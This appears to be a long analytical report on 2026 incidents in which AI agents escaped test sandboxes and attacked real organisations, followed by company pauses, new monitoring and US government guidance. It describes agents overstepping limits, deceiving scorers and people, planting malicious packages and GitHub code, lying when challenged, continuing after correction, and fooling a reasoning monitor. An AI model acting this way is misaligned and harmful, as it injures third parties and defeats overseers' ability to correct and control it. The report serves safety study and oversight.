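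The danger that isolation will fail very likely grows with capability. The agents found several flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about, and a more capable model would presumably find more. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may discover new vulnerabilities and attack the security controls themselves. An agent needs only one gap that the sandbox's designers missed, and tens of thousands of agents searching at once and sharing what they find are likely to discover even an obscure one.

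Defenders can use the same models, and OpenAI plans to have its own AI systems test its sandboxes continuously. This should help a lot against known kinds of weakness. A machine with no network connection is also much harder to escape from, however clever the agent. But agents need software packages and data to do realistic work, and customers pay for agents' ability to act on other systems. Complete isolation is therefore practical for a few dangerous tests but not for most training or ordinary use.

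Monitoring may become less reliable as well. OpenAI says the agents reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the scorer, and its new alarms depend on such explicit reasoning. The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning even while falsifying their actions, and one suggested that its thoughts "aren't necessarily logged". A model that understood its situation better might realise that people were reading its thoughts.

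Greater capability could also reduce the danger in some ways. An agent that is better at hacking gets stuck less often, and the agents that went looking for help were mainly stuck ones. But skill doesn't help with an impossible task, and OpenAI says it is difficult, at the scale of its training, to make sure every task can be solved as intended. A better understanding of what the developer wants wouldn't necessarily stop an agent either, since the agents in July generally knew they were outside their task and continued.

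The research model was comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it specifically for persistence, so scale alone was not the deciding factor. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board. A developer could therefore keep larger models and reduce the danger by training them to stop when they are stuck. This would be commercially difficult, because the companies are trying to sell agents that work for days without giving up.

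### What one breach cannot settle

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with their safeguards lowered, and many had been given impossible tasks. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would attack a stranger's servers, and OpenAI's tests suggest the rate would be far lower. But the hacking test doesn't explain everything. The first message on the improvised board was about a protein file, and one of the first attempts to break out, on 8 May, came from an agent trying to complete a spreadsheet.

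The damage was also limited. Hugging Face had to repair its systems and replace its credentials, and some private data was exposed, but nobody has reported physical harm or corrupted public models. Part of the reason is certainly that the agents were looking for information about a scoring program, and most of what a hostile intruder could have done to Hugging Face would not have helped them get it. The agents' restraint may also have contributed, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether they would have done something worse if it had been useful.

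Above all, the breach can't show that developers are unable to correct this kind of training. OpenAI hadn't understood how serious the behaviour was until July, so it had not knowingly tried and failed to remove it. The incident is good evidence that training can produce agents that break through limits in pursuit of a reward, and that a leading company can overlook this for two months. That is a strong reason to change the training, and to stop training the models concerned until the change has been shown to work. It is a weaker reason for every developer to halt, because the fault in OpenAI's rewards might be unique to OpenAI. Similar behaviour in models that other developers had trained separately would make that much less likely.

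## Breaches during other tests: faulty set-up or faulty model

Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and the UK's AISI had both reported agents attacking outsiders during hacking tests. Anthropic's tests had been connected to the internet by mistake, while AISI had connected its agents deliberately. A victim would notice little difference, but an agent that uses access left open by mistake is much weaker evidence of misalignment than one that deceives people to get what it needs.

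### A connection left open

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, which, like ExploitGym, ask a model to break in and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, built the environments.

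In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a piece of software that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for its target to install it. It needed an email address to do this. At first it couldn't find a way to get one without a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package was online for about an hour,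 and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

The third model was an internal one that Anthropic used for research. After the test environment shut down its target machine at 24 hours, the model scanned about 9,000 addresses for a replacement and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

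In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January 2026. A second search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Other companies' models did similar things in Irregular's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, which were also connected to the internet by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company. Models from Meta and Google also breached real systems. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* names Meta's Muse Spark among the similar cases.

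### What the prompts told the models

In the prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack.

The false statement matters a great deal in assigning blame. Suppose a fire officer tells recruits that a house is an empty training prop, and they break down the door of somebody's home. Most people would blame the officer, at least until the recruits found dinner on the table and kept going. Hacking exercises usually contain realistic details, so a realistic server gave Claude no clear reason to stop. Anthropic therefore judged in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

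The prompts also told the models "You do not have internet access" but gave no rule for what to do if they found that they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, and to list which targets and actions the exercise permits.

Six weeks after its first report, Anthropic revised its conclusion that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It had based that conclusion on Claude's written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation, and it now thinks it shouldn't have made such a strong claim on that basis. After a closer study, it blamed the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have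 prevented the incidents, so both the set-up and the models were at fault.

### The UK test, where access was deliberate

AISI ran its tests between 25 and 28 July. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would show what a capable attacker could do. The developers' cyber filters were off, as they had been in Anthropic's tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

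Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent had failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods when it noticed that a machine on the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly assumed that a stranger's GitHub project belonged to its target.

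The agent then submitted malicious code to the project, disguised as a bug fix, and created a fake reviewer to vouch for it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, claimed to have fixed an innocent mistake and quietly put in a new version of the malware. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant.

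Deception of this kind was new. According to The Record, AISI observed that agents in earlier documented cases had deceived automated graders rather than people, as OpenAI's agents tried to do to graders in July. Another Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub login details so that other agents on the same test could use them, and later agents did.

AISI's set-up also had faults. In some runs a badly written prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going outside the task, and AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Anthropic's prompts had given Claude an excuse that AISI's agents lacked, since AISI meant its agents to have real internet access.

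### What the models knew

If an agent cannot tell that it has left the exercise, the resulting harm is an accident. Each of the three models in Anthropic's first report had at least some way to tell.

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, but it wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise and that the attack was therefore permitted. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That counts in its favour, although a person who discovered that the target was real would normally ask before continuing.

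Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but in the same step it convinced itself that the internet was simulated. To test whether the model could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed each output it had received, without any context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its steps. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the run kept it from doing so.

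This doesn't prove that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone, and only weak hints of unspoken doubt when examining its internal state. The UK transcripts are just as hard to interpret. According to iTnews, an agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the test.

A transcript is therefore a poor guide to what a model knew, and it can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic ran the PyPI transcript through a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

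### Whether they stopped when corrected

Investigators can more easily observe how a model responds to correction. They can edit the transcript of an incident at a chosen point and run the model from there many times to see what changes.

Anthropic first added technical signs that the system was real, just before the point in each replay where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without them. When Anthropic instead stated bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued with the original plan, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

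In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if it had taken three steps since reading it.

The GitHub attack was harder to stop. On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of it. Anthropic replayed the episode from a point where Mythos 5 went on to start the attack 83 per cent of the time. Infobae reports that this fell to 13 per cent when the researchers edited the model's own notes to warn that real people could be hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers raised this only to 5 per cent. AISI got a similar result. Kumari reports that the model continued after AISI repeatedly told it that its targets were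 real people with no connection to the test, often acknowledging the harm before it went on.

Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model is convinced by its own progress notes that the plan is sound, and it discounts whatever comes later. This would explain why a blunt warning stopped the PyPI plan before the model had committed to it, but failed to stop the GitHub attack once the model was committed.

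The replays probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Anthropic acknowledges that a model continuing a transcript full of its own harmful actions may be imitating them. But real agents also work from long records of their own actions, so this tendency matters outside the experiment too. A model that is honestly mistaken about its target should stop when somebody points out the mistake. By that standard, the GitHub attack was misalignment once it was under way, even if it began with confusion.

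The internal research model looked better in July because it had stopped without prompting, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Whether a repaired test removes the behaviour

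If the set-up alone were to blame, repairing it should be enough, and one repair worked well. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where its target disappeared, the model gave up within four steps every time. Much of the trouble in these tests seems to come from giving agents an impossible task and no way to abandon it.

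The UK runs are less encouraging because some agents misbehaved even when the task was solvable. AISI (2026) treats containment and the model's behaviour as separate problems. It says test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, and it has also investigated why the model behaved as it did.

Anthropic looked for the cause in its training. It found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. In a separate, more informative experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that had allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic reports that neither the same model before this training nor several of its released models behaved as badly.

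Anthropic's result shows that rewards for cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5. The explanation is at least plausible, because Anthropic found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training environments when it reviewed them in the spring.

Some evidence also suggests that developers can correct the fault. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In another test, more training aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning.

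But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in this test they were right. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models' better score reflects better training or a better ability to recognise tests. If the models have mainly become better at recognising tests, they may be no safer when the target is real.

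### Whether other developers' models do it

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all attacked real systems in Irregular's tests, so it is hard to attribute the July breach to a peculiarity of OpenAI's training. But these results are weaker evidence than four separate discoveries would be, because Irregular built all the tests, and the same mistake in a test can mislead several models in the same way.

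AISI's test allows a better comparison, because different models faced the same challenge. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In Anthropic's October replays, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack 83 per cent of the time, and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. Kumari says AISI has also seen other models carry out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations. Models from more than one developer therefore behave this way, but Mythos 5 did so far more often than the others in both comparisons.

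Both sides of the argument about a halt can use this. Several companies' models behave this way, so the cause may be a practice the companies share, such as rewarding agents for finishing difficult tasks by almost any means. But if capability alone were responsible, models of similar ability should behave alike. Anthropic thinks its internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, yet the research model checked much more carefully whether its surroundings were real, and admitted its bias when questioned. That suggests a company can make a model considerably less reckless without making it less capable. This would be more reassuring if Anthropic's pre-release tests had revealed how reckless Mythos 5 was, but the company did not notice before these incidents.

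### Why these are not failure rates

The UK test doesn't show that Mythos 5 would attack third parties one time in five when customers use it, because the testers had told it to hack something, switched off the filters and given it open access to the internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Most of the 17 actions were part of one agent's campaign, so they weren't 17 independent failures.

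The 83 per cent figure is even less representative of ordinary use. It measures what Mythos 5 does from one point in one transcript, after it had already failed at the intended task and found the wrong project. The figure is useful for comparing models, or replays with and without a warning, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would reach that point.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 could mislead in the other direction. The rate is very small but nearly meaningless, because the 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and many of them may never have presented it with a real target.

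Commercial products also have protections that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July. However, Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off, and at the end of August it was still writing safety practices for them. The test results are more relevant to those partners than to ordinary chatbot users.

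### Two cases outside the hacking tests

Hacking tests cannot explain every incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent overstepped on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No capture-the-flag exercise had given it a reason to treat the site as a target. Anyone may read published statistics, so visiting such a portal isn't a breach in itself. The important questions are whether the agent knew it was going past a limit and whether it would have stopped if told to. A single case is also weak evidence of how often this happens.

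On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a near miss that may be more revealing. An agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email but never ran them. OpenAI tentatively traced the behaviour to training against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text). A model trained on many examples of such attacks may learn to carry them out as well as resist them, but this is a guess.

The agent didn't run the scripts, but that may have been luck. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, and replays suggested that it usually wouldn't have. OpenAI could test this by replaying its agent's run from the moment the scripts were ready to use. If the agent ran them in a large share of replays, the near miss would be about as worrying as an actual theft of email.

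If OpenAI's explanation holds up, it also weakens the case for correcting training instead of stopping it, because the training in question was meant to make the model safer. A developer that trains away one weakness may create another, which it must then find before an agent acts on it.

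## What developers paused or withheld in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back finished models and limited what customers could do with new ones. Several of these incidents prompted such steps, but the companies took others without any incident.

The table lists the main measures. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before any RL.

| Developer | What it stopped or withheld | How long | Stated ground | What carried on |
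|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face breach; signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Smaller-scale training; jobs that met new security rules |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outside testers; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Break-ins during tests | Other training |
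| OpenAI | General access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | From its release, with access to widen later | Critical cyber capability | Release of the rest of the model |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, until 1 October | An agent got past internet restrictions | Security testing |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Frontier training, from 1 October |
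| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Security and alignment | Small-scale research |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Misuse | Internal use |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Time to study the model | Use in safety and security research |

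### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI had restricted one model over its behaviour before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Staff paused access after they noticed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. They wrote new tests based on it, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

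The pauses after the breach worked much the same way on a larger scale. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes that pause in the past tense, but the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold at that point. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

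OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs more strictly and remove vulnerable shared services of the kind the agents had exploited in July. It also extended its monitoring to all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, before this rule, staff had looked at a genuine alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

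OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the breach, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations, but its response that summer was narrower. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had suspended cyber evaluations by outside testers and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The suspension affected only testing. The pause affected training in those environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises its tasks, but no other training.

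OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents but reached different conclusions about whether to stop. On 14 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's other reason for slowing down in August was a capability rather than an incident. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in 2023, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

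On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and that the company told the White House about it voluntarily. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had written the rule years earlier and followed it without waiting for anyone to get hurt, even though this set back its own work.

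By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In one test, experts had the model attack a hardened web browser. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In another test, the model went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. At first only a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber abilities, and more defenders would follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a model trained to refuse harmful cyber requests. In tests designed to trick it into helping, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI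 also relies on filters and account monitoring.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave as the agents had in July. It gave the models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. If this result holds outside the test, it is good evidence that developers can train the behaviour out while making a model more capable. But OpenAI built the test after the breach, and Astra may have recognised it as a test.

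Reaching the Critical level therefore changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but it didn't stop OpenAI from building a stronger model. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra.

### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (Inference means running a trained model.) Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that the gap was closed and to attack its own systems to look for other gaps.

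Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. The company said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

This pause has ended. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, refer to it in the past tense in the company's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, and say it came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had announced on 23 October that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length at 11 days, which fits a start on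 20 September. The general pause lasted six days if it began only when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. ANI quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with each other. Before resuming, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had found. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That claim is fairly modest, because it doesn't rule out difficult routes or escapes that the monitors would detect.

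On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI also gave up on the model involved in the September incident, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". This matters more to the argument about training than the pause does. After the July breach, the company could point to faulty reward signals that had rewarded agents for getting around limits, but in September the agent broke out even though the signal was correct. That weakens the assumption that a developer only has to correct the reward, though one lapse doesn't prove that penalties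 fail, because a model may need many of them before its behaviour changes. OpenAI chose not to train this model any further to see whether the penalty would eventually work.

### A faster switch and safety cases

OpenAI's monitors caught the September agent, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff were then unsure whether to stop it. It continued for about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, although the August rule gave staff 30 minutes.

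The company has since built a central system for stopping models, called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests to the models fail until it is working again. The delay in September came from people taking time to decide, so a faster switch would have saved little time. The monitor, another AI model, can now order a stop itself, which helps more.

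Any job in which a model acts as an agent must now also have an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the job is safe to run. OpenAI wants developers to make this argument before an RL run begins, which is a change from looking for the cause after something goes wrong. But the run that went wrong in September had a safety case. It assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, though the second was true. Writing such assumptions down makes them easier to test, preferably by someone who didn't build the system.

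### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI announced it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company's researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks, but it had shown unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar" for safety and alignment.

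Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Without comparable test results for the two models, nobody outside the company can say that alignment got worse, but good behaviour in one version didn't guarantee it in the next.

Withholding the model protects customers and third parties whose systems a customer's agent might have attacked, but OpenAI can still run the model internally and use what it has learned to train the model's successor.

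### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the parameters needed to run it) from theft, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters get better at catching misuse, which has delayed some launches.

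Small-scale research continues while Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its RL, pretraining and inference teams to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It is also reviewing its RL environments and pretraining data. The staff moves may slow the company more than the delay, because those staff will still be working on safety after January.

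Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller given METR's estimate, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. As a rough illustration, if a new generation took six months then and takes three now, a six-week delay would bring it to four and a half months, still faster than last year.

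Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later ones more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work once it has judged internal use safe. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build its successor. Two weeks isn't long for this, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait probably doesn't slow Anthropic much, because its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model.

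The Hugging Face breach had changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development before the delay. He says that no incident caused the delay, and that seems to be true of the immediate decision. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the breach as one of two reasons for slowing down, along with AI's growing part in building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He also argued that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it. An incident at one company can therefore help to delay training at another months later, even if nobody lists it as the cause.

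### Which reasons reached training

Fear of misuse led mostly to limits on release. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities, and Anthropic held back new models until it had better filters. Astra's hacking ability also interrupted its development, but largely because OpenAI's policy covers harm from a model acting on its own as well as from malicious users.

Uninstructed behaviour was more often a factor in decisions to pause training. It contributed to both of OpenAI's training pauses and to Anthropic's pause of its riskier RL environments. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, because OpenAI announced only a delay in release in response to its unauthorised behaviour.

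OpenAI's September pause seems to have covered more of its work than the two-week RL pause did, although the incident behind it was far less damaging. In September a single agent had asked a chatbot questions, while the RL pause followed an attack on a company by hundreds of agents. OpenAI probably stopped more in September because it had spent the summer closing off such escapes, and an agent had found another way out. It makes sense to take a recurrence after a repair this seriously, because it is better evidence of whether narrow fixes are working than the size of the damage is.

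It is unclear whether any of OpenAI's measures stopped pretraining. The September wording could cover all training or only training with tools, and the company mentioned RL and internal inference when it announced that work had resumed. Anthropic's delay clearly affected pretraining, and it was the one measure not prompted by a particular incident.

### No competitor had to stop

None of these measures bound another company. Constantin reports that Anthropic didn't match OpenAI's August pause, and that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its own delay. Altman and Brockman complain in their essay that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

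They propose that developers agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't say who would check compliance with the agreement or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers. Without a verifier, a cautious company would be in much the same position as OpenAI was in September.

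Fear of rivals is also part of the case against stopping at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An agreement that bound those states would largely answer this objection. But Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, which an agreement would not address. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show how much of his opposition depends on fear of rivals.

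### Restraint, or maintenance

The pauses do show that companies can act on a warning before a disaster. OpenAI interrupted valuable work twice within three months and abandoned two models, although the incidents had killed nobody. It also accepted a large continuing cost for monitoring. People often claim that competition makes such restraint impossible, and that now looks too strong. Investors didn't obviously object either. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks when it announced its delay, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. (They may have risen for other reasons, or because investors thought six weeks hardly mattered.)

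The pauses also help companies prepare for a halt. A company that has never stopped its models may not know which jobs are running, who can shut them down or how long that takes. OpenAI found in September that it couldn't reliably stop its models, and built a better system.

A less generous reading is that these were temporary stops to fix problems, not decisions to scale back development. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and the hold on its largest run ended before September. In each case the company set the conditions for restarting and decided for itself that it had met them. The embedded evaluators that both companies have promised to admit could provide an outside check, but thezvi says they haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised. He also doubts Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build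 AI safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

This criticism is stronger as a prediction of what the companies will do than as proof that they acted wrongly. If better isolation and training really make the next run safe, a short pause is the right length. But every published restart followed a repair that the developer considered good enough, and no company has yet said publicly that its repairs failed and that it would therefore stop making its models more capable.

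Anthropic may face that decision in January. If it starts pretraining on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the safety work succeeded or the company just decided to stop waiting, unless Anthropic publishes the requirements it set for itself and lets someone else check the results.

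## How governments responded to the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves decided when to pause and resume in 2026. Four responses to the incidents emerged in Washington that autumn, differing mainly in how much control over that decision they would take from the companies. Three federal agencies wrote advice on handling incidents, and the White House signed an accord with six companies on self-supervision. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, proposed a law to slow the leading developers down. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to stop them, at least temporarily.

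### Ten practices for handling incidents

NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance on 16 October for control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits without being told to. Like security teams planning for a break-in, the agencies assume that an incident will probably happen and that a company should know beforehand what to do. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

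| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the damage and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

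Much of the advice on preparation addresses things that went wrong in the summer. The agencies want agents to work on single-use machines where possible and to communicate only through intended channels, whereas OpenAI's agents had used a shared server as a message board. They want companies to tell agents the scope and limits of each task, which Anthropic and AISI had not fully done in their tests. They also want companies to give outsiders a way to report an incident. In July, OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials.

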